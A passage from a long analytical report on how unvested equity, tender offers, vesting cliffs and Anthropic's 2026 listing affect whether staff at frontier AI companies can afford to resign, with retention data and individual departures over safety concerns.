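Several of the studies do not separate people who stop working from people who move to another employer. The original employer loses them either way, but the two groups need very different amounts of money before they can leave. People who stop working must live on savings, while those who move usually get another salary and perhaps a grant to replace the one they gave up.

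In the draft by Jochem and colleagues, 169 companies lost an executive after vesting options early. Executives from 29 of them took top posts at other companies in the sample within two years. Their total pay nearly doubled, from $2.5 million to $4.6 million, with most of the increase in equity. Executives from the other 140 companies may have retired, taken time off, joined a company outside the sample or accepted a lesser post.

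Earnings data can also hide these moves. A researcher who leaves an AI company to work the same hours at a charity for a third of the pay would look like a colleague who cut their hours by two-thirds. A move to a better-paying rival would look like extra work. Golosov and colleagues also examined retirement, starting a business and moves between jobs as separate outcomes, but the 50-cent figure combines them all.

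Enough savings to live on for two years could let a researcher who matters to a national project resign on principle and look for another job. Retiring would take far more money, so the lottery estimates set too high a bar for judging whether a researcher can afford to leave a particular employer.

### Why AI researchers may behave differently

Chief executives are a poor comparison for AI researchers in some respects. A researcher no longer held back by unvested equity would probably find another job faster than an executive would, because several AI companies compete for the same researchers, while few companies need a new chief executive at any given time. The early vesting also came as a surprise, so executives who had been waiting for their options could all leave at once. AI staff know their vesting dates from the start and can plan around them, which should spread departures out unless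 a company suddenly changes its terms.

The sums also differ, although comparing them in dollars may be misleading. An extra $0.8 million is small beside many AI grants, but it was about a year's equity pay for the executives who received it. The hypothetical researcher halfway through a four-year grant would forfeit two years' worth, without counting any rise in the share price. Unvested equity could therefore have at least as strong a hold on AI researchers as it had on these executives, if people judge a loss against their usual pay. But staff who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares may care less if they judge the loss against the wealth they would keep.

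Ordinary staff with option grants are closer to researchers in rank but usually have much less money at stake. Studies of them probably understate how strongly a multimillion-dollar grant discourages a researcher from leaving for a university. They may overstate how strongly it discourages a move to a rival that replaces lost equity, because few employers would do that for an average employee.

Companies seem to grant options mainly to stop staff leaving for rivals. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) studies American states that adopted a legal doctrine that made employees less likely to move to competing firms. Affected companies cut option grants to both executives and ordinary staff, especially if they spent heavily on research and had rivals nearby. When states later rejected the doctrine, companies increased their grants again. Companies can be worried enough about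 losing staff to break the law. Google, Apple and other Silicon Valley firms secretly agreed not to hire one another's workers, and a class action over this ended in a $415 million settlement in 2015, according to Aldatmaz and colleagues.

Lottery winners get their money by chance, whereas the largest fortunes at an AI company tend to go to people who joined when it was small and its success uncertain. Many of them probably cared about the work more than most employees do, so they might keep working with a fortune that would lead a typical lottery winner to retire. They might also resign sooner if they came to think the company was doing harm.

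Many AI researchers also have unvested equity to lose, which a lottery prize does not include. The lottery results are most useful for researchers who have sold a large block of shares and have little left to vest. The vesting studies are a better guide for those in the middle of a large grant.

None of these studies covers tender offers. The nearest equivalent is a stock market listing, but after a tender offer staff still depend on the company for a chance to sell their remaining shares. If that chance is as valuable to staff as theory predicts, fewer of them should leave after a tender offer than after a listing that gives them the same amount of cash.

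## What AI staff hold and what they have been able to sell

Press reports and stock exchange filings show roughly which AI staff have been able to sell their equity, and how much. Several hundred of OpenAI's longest-serving staff have sold millions of dollars of equity. Anthropic's employees hold equity worth very large sums on paper, but in early December 2026 they were still waiting to sell at least 90% of it.

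### OpenAI's share sales

OpenAI's late-2024 tender offer was small by later standards. Each person could sell up to $10 million of equity, at $210 a unit. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to buy up to $1.5 billion of equity, according to CNBC. OpenAI was then worth $157 billion.

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity. Published valuations for this sale conflict. The best figure is $500 billion, which CNBC reported in the week the sale closed. OpenAI had raised the limit to $30 million a person, and about 75 people sold that much. Together they took $2.25 billion, just over a third of the money. The other sellers, about 525 people, averaged

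($6.6 billion − 75 × $30 million) ÷ 525 ≈ $8.3 million.

Since there were "more than 600" sellers, the true average for this group is slightly lower. Most of them sold much less than the limit, either because they had no more equity they were allowed to sell or because they wanted to keep some.

OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, so over a third of the allowance went unused. This is weak evidence that staff were confident in the company's future, although CNBC reported that people inside OpenAI read it that way, and they may be right. The 75 people who sold the maximum might have sold more if OpenAI had let them. Sellers also needed to have held their equity for more than two years, which ruled out anyone who joined after the autumn of 2023. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and roughly 3,000 by the time of the sale, so most of the workforce was ineligible.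 A large share of the eligible staff probably did sell.

The people who sold made enough money to change what they could afford to do. A California resident taxed at the top capital-gains rates would pay about 37% and keep $5.2 million from a sale of $8.3 million. At a yield of 4%, that provides about $210,000 a year, less than an AI researcher's salary but more than most households live on. Someone who sold the full $30 million would keep almost $19 million. If the American lottery study's results held well beyond ordinary prizes, a researcher earning $500,000 would give up most of their earnings after receiving a fortune close to that size.

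In August 2026 OpenAI bought roughly $7 billion of equity from its staff with its own money. It therefore did not need to find investors who would accept its price, but it had less left to spend on computing power. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to buy, because staff at SpaceX and Anthropic, unlike its own, would soon have a public market for their shares. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had listed in June, and Anthropic was preparing to list.

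A $7 billion total doesn't show how much each seller received. If 600 people sold all of it, they received nearly $12 million each on average, and many of them could stop working. If 3,000 people shared it equally, they received about $2.3 million each, enough to pay for a few years between jobs but probably too little for a San Francisco engineer to retire on. The October 2025 sale is more informative because the number of sellers and the number who reached the limit are both known.

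### Anthropic's staff kept their shares

Anthropic offered its staff less cash in its early years. In its first buyback, in 2025, people who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Information, a technology news site. In early 2026 the company arranged a larger tender offer that valued it at about $350 billion. Investors bought fewer shares than they had hoped because staff preferred to keep theirs.

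That decision paid off. When Anthropic listed about nine months later, the offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, more than four times its earlier valuation. The gain per share was smaller because the company had issued new shares in between, but it was still large.

Oyer and Schaefer's idea that share-based pay attracts optimists would explain why staff kept their shares, but there are more ordinary explanations too. Employees who expected a listing within a year had little reason to sell early at a price the company had negotiated, and selling would have meant paying tax sooner. Some staff also intended to give away much of their equity. Anthropic's job advertisements once promised to match employees' donations of equity three to one, on up to half of a grant, so selling shares for personal use was unusually costly for anyone who planned to donate.

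Employees who turned down the tender offer went into the listing with more wealth but less cash than if they had accepted it. A tender offer makes resigning easier only for employees who accept it.

### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. On the first day of trading, 19 November, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, took the staff's holdings from the company's amended registration statement, the document that a company files with the American securities regulator before listing. Employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price these were worth approximately

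1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives an estimate of $232 billion for the holdings of Anthropic’s 5,300 employees, an average of about $44 million each.

Few employees have a holding close to that average. Hill.com used a model to estimate how the wealth was distributed, and Cameron and IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) gives matching figures. The figures imply the following breakdown.

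| Estimated equity | Employees | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | 600 | 11% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 2,200 | 42% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 2,300 | 43% |
| Less than $1 million | 200 | 4% |

The median employee has somewhat more than $10 million, perhaps a quarter or a third of the average. The richest 600 together must hold at least $60 billion, and probably far more. If the second group averaged $30 million and the third $4 million, the top group would hold about two-thirds of the total.

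These figures are estimates. Fore cites CNBC for "at least 400" early hires with $100 million or more, which is compatible with 600 but could also mean many fewer. Former employees and consultants may own some of the awards, in which case current staff have less than the $44 million average suggests. But the total probably leaves out shares that employees bought with their options and already own outright.

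Reports of the company's value seem to use different share counts. Cameron puts it at over $2 trillion at one point on the first day and $1.27 trillion at the close, but the share price fell by much less than that. A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, while $1.27 trillion at $97.17 implies about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes options and stock units that have not yet become shares. If so, staff awards would account for more than half of the difference between the two counts.

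Other recent listings have made a smaller share of employees rich. At SpaceX, thousands of current and former workers, from welders to executives, became millionaires, and about 400 had stakes worth more than $100 million, according to Fortune. SpaceX was 24 years old to Anthropic's five, and had more than twice as many employees.

Anthropic's seven founders hold stakes of about $19.9 billion each, according to Fore, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They took nearly $2 billion out of the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). They also keep control through a company they own, which has 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Other employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on a few matters and has no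 financial value, so they lose no money by giving it up when they leave.

### How much of it has vested

The figures for options and other awards combine vested and unvested equity, but Anthropic's headcount growth gives a rough idea of the split. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS, and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least 4,300 of them, or four in five, had joined within the previous 21 months. On a standard four-year schedule, none of them would have vested half of their first grant by the day of the listing.

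Options with an average purchase price of $2.91 make up about 60% of the staff's total holdings. At that price, most of them must date from when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value, and many have probably vested. There are probably a few hundred early employees with very large holdings, much of which have vested, and several thousand newer ones with smaller holdings, most of which have not.

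Suppose an employee joined in March 2025 on the standard schedule, with stock units worth $10 million at the offer price. By the day of the listing, 20 months later, about $4.2 million of the units would have vested, and an employee who resigned that day would have forfeited the other $5.8 million. Newspapers would count this person among the 2,800 who have $10 million, though more than half of that is pay for work not yet done.

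A colleague who joined in early 2022 would have vested their entire original grant before the listing. Only refresh grants would still give that person a financial reason to stay, and these would have to be enormous to matter much compared with $100 million. So unvested equity probably gives Anthropic's longest-serving staff the least reason to stay.

### When Anthropic's staff may sell

The usual 180-day lockup would have kept Anthropic's staff from selling until mid-May 2027, but Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the terms in the amendment of 10 November. Current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 316 million shares from the first trading day, but no more than 10% of all the locked-up securities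 the group held.

At the offer price, 316 million shares were worth $26 billion, four times what OpenAI's people sold in October 2025. There is no published total for the shares Anthropic's staff sold. They were reluctant to sell in the earlier tender offer, which suggests that some may have kept their shares again.

The cap in the filing applies to the group as a whole, but Fore reports that each employee other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their own stock. Both accounts would be correct if Anthropic divided the allowance in proportion to what people held. Under any other division, an early employee might have been able to sell a larger or smaller share of their holding than a recent hire.

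It is also unclear whether a person's 10% limit counts unvested units. If 316 million shares are a tenth of the group's total, that total is about 3.2 billion, close to the 2.9 billion options and other awards. The filing's total therefore seems to include unvested awards. If Anthropic used the same basis for individuals, the employee who joined in March 2025 could have sold $1 million of shares at the offer price on the first day, compared with $420,000 if it counted only vested units. Income tax could take about half of either amount, so a person whom the press describes as having $10 million might have had between $200,000 and $500,000 in cash after the first day.

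That would still cover a year or more without a salary, but it is much less than the roughly $5 million a typical OpenAI seller kept after the October 2025 sale.

According to Fore, staff can sell another 35% of their stock after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. The November amendment also lists four dates, 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus, when other restricted shares may become eligible for sale, again with caps and conditions. Some of those shares may belong to outside investors. Anthropic set its price on 18 November, and if the prospectus bears that date, the four dates are 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February.

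Staged releases reduce, but do not remove, the danger that thousands of employees will sell on the same morning and drive the price down. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned before the listing that expiring lockups could contribute to a broader fall in the market, EconoTimes reports. An employee who is thinking of leaving faces several waits of a few weeks instead of one wait of six months. The filing puts former employees in the same group as current ones, so resigning should not by itself delay when anyone can sell. That is a clear improvement on private tender offers, in which OpenAI had at times put former staff at a disadvantage.

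### How quickly the sums change

Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, Moadel reported on 24 November in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026). They touched $73.85 that week. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, their highest close since the listing, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

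Between the low and that close, the 2.9 billion staff awards gained about $95 billion, or $18 million for each current employee. The employee with $10 million at the offer price had $8.9 million at the low and $12.8 million at the end of the month. The unvested part rose from $5.2 million to $7.5 million, so the cost of resigning went up by $2.3 million in about a week, for reasons unrelated to the job.

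Staff could sell little of their equity at either price. An employee who plans to resign once their shares reach a certain value may see the price rise past that point and fall back before the next release date. Swings this large also give a cautious employee reason to sell as soon as the rules permit.

### Vesting terms at the main companies

The companies also made their vesting terms more generous while their staff were growing rich. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and removed it in December. This report supports Built In's account of the old terms. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change should let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before they had earned any equity.

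A cliff is a risk for recruits who give up unvested shares at another company to join OpenAI, because OpenAI might dismiss them or reorganise their team before any of their new equity vests. In the earlier example of a $2 million grant, a researcher who left after five months would have received nothing under the old terms, but would keep about $208,000 without a cliff. OpenAI gave up some of its hold over new staff in their first months so that more recruits would accept its offers.

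xAI had dropped its own cliff in the late summer of 2025, the Journal reported, after difficulty in attracting candidates, and more people then accepted its offers. Anthropic is reported to have a cliff of six months. It has been winning recruits from its rivals, so it may have felt less pressure to shorten the wait.

Google DeepMind and Meta pay in shares of long-public companies. Employees can sell vested shares during ordinary trading windows, so those shares are close to cash. Google vests roughly two-thirds of a typical grant in the first two years, which makes its offers look more attractive to candidates who compare first-year pay. The original grant then gives employees less reason to stay in later years, so Google has to rely more on refresh grants.

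| Company | Wait before the first shares vest | Usual schedule | How staff can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None since December 2025 | Four years, in equal portions | Sales that the company arranges |
| Anthropic | Six months, as reported | Probably four years | Stock exchange, in stages after the listing |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None since late summer 2025 | Varies by grant | Stock exchange since June 2026, subject to any lockup |
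| Google DeepMind | No long cliff | Four years, most of it early; three for some researchers | Stock exchange |
| Meta | No long cliff | Four years, in quarterly portions | Stock exchange |

The cliff matters less than the attention to it might suggest. It affects people only in their first year, when they know least about the company's secrets and often have the least reason to object to its conduct. For a researcher two years into the job, the size of the unvested balance and the chance to sell matter far more, and neither depends on the cliff.

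### Retention bonuses and the offers of 2025

Companies make offers between rounds of refresh grants to keep researchers who seem likely to leave. Reuters reported in May 2025 that OpenAI had offered $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in additional equity to some researchers who were interested in joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Some of them had to stay for only a year to receive the whole bonus. According to the same report, Google DeepMind had offered leading researchers packages worth $20 million a year, made special grants outside its normal pay round, and shortened vesting from four years to three on some awards.

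A shorter vesting schedule gives staff a stronger incentive to stay each year, but for fewer years. If a $12 million grant vests over three years instead of four, the researcher earns $4 million a year instead of $3 million. After three years, however, the grant is fully vested, whereas the four-year grant would still have $3 million left to vest.

Meta then made larger offers. After releasing a disappointing model in the spring of 2025, it wanted to assemble a new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, within months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that such sums were for a small number of senior posts and were not simple signing bonuses. Wired reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first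 year and some shares that vested immediately. Meta disputed press accounts of the packages' size and structure.

The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta doubled it to about $250 million, of which as much as $100 million could be paid in the first year. On those terms, the researcher could leave after a year with $100 million but would give up about $150 million. Meta had to offer large early payments to recruit people, but it deferred most of the money to retain them.

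Offers on this scale are much larger than the unvested equity of almost anyone who receives them (B far exceeds U in the earlier formula), so leaving for Meta is profitable. But they went to a few dozen people at most, and did not help anyone who wanted to leave for a university or a charity.

OpenAI's response covered many more people. In August 2025, shortly before it released GPT-5, it promised special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, a third of its workforce, according to The Verge. Engineers could expect hundreds of thousands of dollars on average, and the most sought-after researchers several million. OpenAI would pay the awards quarterly over two years, in cash, shares or both. Altman told staff that the company had been reviewing pay because of movement in the market.

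A company that pays in instalments, rather than giving a bonus at the start, can stop paying when an employee leaves. It does not have to recover money the employee may already have spent, which the law sometimes prevents it from doing. Employees also have less to fear from resigning, because they never have to pay anything back. The Wall Street Journal estimated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee by the end of 2025.

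Anthropic responded differently to the Meta offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview in the summer of 2025 that the company would not abandon its fixed pay levels to match them for individuals, because it would be unfair to pay someone Meta had happened to pick ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He added that many of the staff who had offers refused even to talk to Meta. Their Anthropic equity was already rising quickly, so anyone who stayed until the listing may have done nearly as well as some of those who accepted. Fore notes that the company has since tried harder to hire people who care more about the work than the pay. This is a sensible precaution, because most of its staff are now rich enough to leave.

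## Who has left, and what leaving cost them

There is little sign yet that many frontier AI staff have left. No AI company publishes how many researchers resign or how much equity they give up. The best counts come from firms that study public career profiles, and the best evidence on cost comes from a few people who told journalists what they had given up.

### Counts of who stays and who moves

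SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of each company's new employees were still there two years later. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, instead compared how many people each company hired with how many left (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

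| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied loss per year | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 in 2025 |

The two firms counted different people. SignalFire included every kind of employee, and its Meta figure covers the whole company. Zeki left out managers and non-technical staff, and may have missed researchers without public profiles. According to SignalFire (2026), large technology companies lose about 9% of their engineers each year. Anthropic's retention, which the press often treats as exceptional, was therefore close to normal for the industry, though new recruits usually leave at a higher rate than long-serving engineers.

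Heavy hiring raises Zeki's ratio of hires to departures even if just as many people leave, so fast-growing companies look better at keeping staff. If research staff grew in 2025 at their average rate since 2022, which was 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, then for every 100 researchers at the start of the year, Anthropic would have lost about 7 (152 ÷ (22 − 1)) and OpenAI about 21 (97 ÷ (5.7 − 1)). Both methods show OpenAI losing people faster.

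The dates don't support attributing OpenAI's lower retention to its earlier and larger share sales. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic employees in SignalFire's count joined between 2021 and early 2023. Most of them reached their second anniversary before Anthropic held its first buyback, so their retention rate is almost no evidence of what staff do once they have cash. OpenAI also went through a crisis in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman, and that may have led more staff to leave than any tender offer did.

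Most of the moves these firms can trace are between rivals. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Nolan reports that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Because rivals often replace lost equity, these moves are little evidence of whether people could afford to leave the industry.

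### Vesting dates, share sales and the listing

It is unknown whether departures cluster after vesting dates or tender offers. SignalFire measured retention at a single point, and Zeki's published ratios mix departures with hiring. Neither linked individual departures to the dates of grants or share sales.

Many career profiles show the months a person joined and left, so someone could at least partly test whether OpenAI's twelve-month vesting cliff made people wait to leave. If it did, resignations in the thirteenth month should have been unusually common until the company shortened the cliff in 2025, and less common afterwards.

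Three people who had built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, left within two weeks, just before the company listed. *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, gives the dates. Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, left on 23 October, and the engineer Thariq Shihipar announced his exit the next day. Cat Wu, the head of product, left on 30 October and joined OpenAI a few days later. All three praised Anthropic, and none gave a specific reason for leaving. Shihipar planned to rest before starting something new, and Morris said he finally had time to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

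The article's question is whether they didn't want the money, but they may have given up less than that implies. Under Anthropic's listing terms, leaving three weeks early did not in itself stop anyone from selling vested shares. Wu joined in August 2024. If she had a standard four-year grant, and if Anthropic ignored her two-week departure to the software company Cursor in 2025, a little over half of it had vested. She forfeited the rest, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it offered her in return.

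Three departures are also too few to count as a wave. Even if Anthropic lost only 5% of its 5,300 staff a year, about ten people would leave every two weeks on average.

On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the prospect of a much larger loss. Anthropic's own filing listed its dependence on key staff as a risk, as Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026) noted. By early December it was too soon to know whether the listing would lead to such a loss. Staff still could not sell most of their shares, and if the listing raised departures by 18%, as Bernstein found for inventors at other technology companies, Anthropic would have lost only about two more people than usual in the first fortnight.

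The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's age and growth, not staff records. If he is right, the typical employee had vested less than a fifth of a first grant when the company listed. A mass departure is more likely among the few hundred early employees, and it could do a lot of damage even though it would barely change the headcount.

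### What individual leavers gave up

Almost nobody who leaves publishes the terms of their grant, but their length of service roughly indicates how much of it they had earned. The table assumes that each person's first grant vested in equal portions over four years, after any cliff.

| Person | Employer and time served | Share of first grant vested | Could sell vested shares on leaving | Next step |
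|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 4 months | None | Had none | Public campaigning |
| Andrew Ho | OpenAI, 8 months | 17% | No | Start-up |
| Cat Wu | Anthropic, 26 months | 54% | Not until the listing | OpenAI |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 42 months | 88% | Only in a company sale | Published criticism of OpenAI |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI, 6 years | All | Only in a company sale | Anthropic, which he later left |
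| David Silver | Google DeepMind, almost 13 years | All | Yes | Start-up |

Among those who left, Coxon gave up the largest share of a grant. He resigned in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He was two months short of Anthropic's six-month cliff, when an eighth of a four-year grant would have vested. That would have been in November, the month the company listed. He resigned before the cliff even though theory predicts that people in his position will wait until just after it.

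He still held equity in OpenAI, where he had started working in 2023, but he has not said how much it is worth or whether he ever sold any. When he moved to Anthropic in May 2026, he would normally have forfeited his unvested OpenAI equity, and the Anthropic grant presumably made up for some of it. He lost the Anthropic grant too when he resigned within four months.

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. His remaining shares are in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but that seems a poor explanation for his warning, which was about the whole industry and would hardly help OpenAI's share price. Accounts of what he alleged differ. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, writes that he publicly blasted Anthropic's safety practices, but Coxon told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead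 and feared that it would do so under pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company listed.

Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 for commercial reasons. He told Roytburg (2026, *'I'm just stuck'*) that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until OpenAI listed and its lockup ended. If OpenAI lists in 2027 with the usual 180-day lockup, he will have waited at least eleven months. If the $700,000 was the vested sixth of a four-year grant, he forfeited the remaining $3.5 million. Under OpenAI's old twelve-month cliff, he would have lost the $700,000 as well.

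Ho thinks the leading AI companies are overvalued. He wrote that OpenAI's value could plausibly fall by half after listing, and urged former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. By his own estimate, he gave up less than the current price suggests. He also disagrees with colleagues who expect AI to start improving itself soon, because he thinks models are still bad at choosing experiments and at other work that is hard to check. He remains in the industry, and his new company will sell training data for such tasks to the AI companies.

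Long-serving Google researchers lose much less by resigning. Their early grants vested years ago, so they forfeit only the unvested part of later awards. Mills mentions several people, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". Her guess is reasonable, but she does not say what any of them held.

The best-known people to leave DeepMind joined rivals or founded companies. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. David Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at the outset and is valued at $5.1 billion. In August Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues. A founder's stake in such a company could easily be worth more than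 the Alphabet shares the founder forfeited by leaving.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended research to products. The losses may be less unusual than they look. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper have left, or about 11% a year, which is almost the same as SignalFire's rate for DeepMind recruits.

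Very large awards do not always keep people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be returning to OpenAI. Researchers told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence and technical freedom as well as pay.

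### The former staff in New York magazine

In October 2026 *New York* magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarises the interviews. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. The article argues that they knew about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the companies' leaders.

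Coxon, one of the eight, said he decided to leave after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the plans for the coming year. Some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time. Jeff Wu, who worked on controlling highly capable AI at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks and that Anthropic justified racing ahead by portraying its competitors as irresponsible. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies independently. He did not want the companies to audit themselves.

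Robinson, who was not reported to be among the eight, published his reasons for leaving in *The Atlantic* that month. He had overseen the safety reports for twelve OpenAI releases, and he criticised a culture of releasing models first and fixing problems afterwards. If he received equity when he joined, he had been there long enough to qualify for the October 2025 share sale, but he has not said whether he sold.

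Several of the interviewees described losing things that no new employer could replace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in the 2024 dispute, recalled a researcher asking who would protect him now that he was nobody. People who leave lose their colleagues, access to computing power and early knowledge of what the next models can do. Coxon said that staying at an AI company had been a way of coping with powerlessness, since he could at least watch the next model being trained. For people who think AI may soon determine everyone's future, these losses could matter more than a few million dollars.

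### Staff who stay and protest

Many more people have objected without resigning. Over 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. When Coxon resigned, several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also stayed, though he said that month that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

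Staff have had some success this way. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, and the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology.

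Equity can encourage this kind of protest. Employees with large unvested grants can object without forfeiting them, as long as the company tolerates the objection, and those who have already sold millions of dollars of shares have less to fear if it does not. Scarce skills also help, and Curi describes generous vesting schedules as one of the perks that top researchers have won.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats this as a sign of how much dissent the company will accept, while OpenAI said the employees had breached the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Whichever account is right, dismissed employees normally lose their unvested equity, and the remaining staff know this.

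### Staying to give the money away

Some employees have a charitable reason to stay. Nolan writes that many of Anthropic's early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some of its members practise "earning to give", taking well-paid jobs so they can donate much of their income.

Anthropic's old promise to match donated equity made resigning especially costly for employees who planned to give equity away. Suppose an employee has $1 million of unvested equity, plans to donate half, and qualifies for the three-to-one match on that half. If the shares vest, charities receive $500,000 from the employee and $1.5 million from the company. If the employee resigns first, charities lose that $2 million and the employee loses the other $500,000. An employee who thinks the donations would do a great deal of good would need a very strong objection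 to the company's work to leave before the shares vest.

The argument applies mainly to people with a lot still to vest. Early employees can usually resign and still donate everything they have earned, and some may want to leave to spend their time giving it away. But until they sell their shares, they have a reason to leave quietly. If their public criticism lowered the share price by 1%, someone planning to donate $100 million in shares would have $1 million less to give.

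Nobody has published a count of how many staff stay in order to fund good causes, and people who want to stay anyway can easily give that reason. In the *New York* interviews, Kokotajlo used the phrase "moral debt" for the way AI companies justify taking risks now by the good they will do once they are powerful. The phrase could also describe an employee who helps build a technology they consider dangerous in order to fund good causes later. Amodei seems more worried about new staff who come for the money and not the mission, a concern he has expressed, according to a source who spoke to Axios.

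### Resignations that never happened

Stories about people who resigned are a biased guide to how strongly equity discourages staff from leaving, because they leave out anyone who stayed for the money. Suppose 200 researchers are equally worried about their company, and half have little unvested equity while the other half have a great deal. Thirty people in the first group resign, and five in the second. A journalist who interviewed all 35 would mostly hear, truthfully, that money had hardly mattered, even though equity had prevented another 25 resignations.

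Those 25 people would be hard to find even in a survey of current staff. Few employees will tell a stranger that they think their work is dangerous and are staying for the shares. Many will also have other reasons, such as the hope of influencing the company from inside, and may not know which one made them stay.

Press coverage is also biased in the other direction. A researcher who gives up an entire grant makes a better story than one who waits for it to vest before leaving, so costly resignations such as Coxon's probably get more than their share of attention. His case shows that a large unvested grant does not keep everyone from leaving, but it can't be used to estimate how many people stay because of one.

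Executives whose options vested early provide the closest thing to a count of the resignations that equity holds back. Their departures roughly doubled once they no longer had to stay to keep their equity. If AI researchers behave similarly, equity is delaying or preventing about as many resignations as the public record contains, though most of those people would probably be leaving for a better job rather than in protest.

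## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

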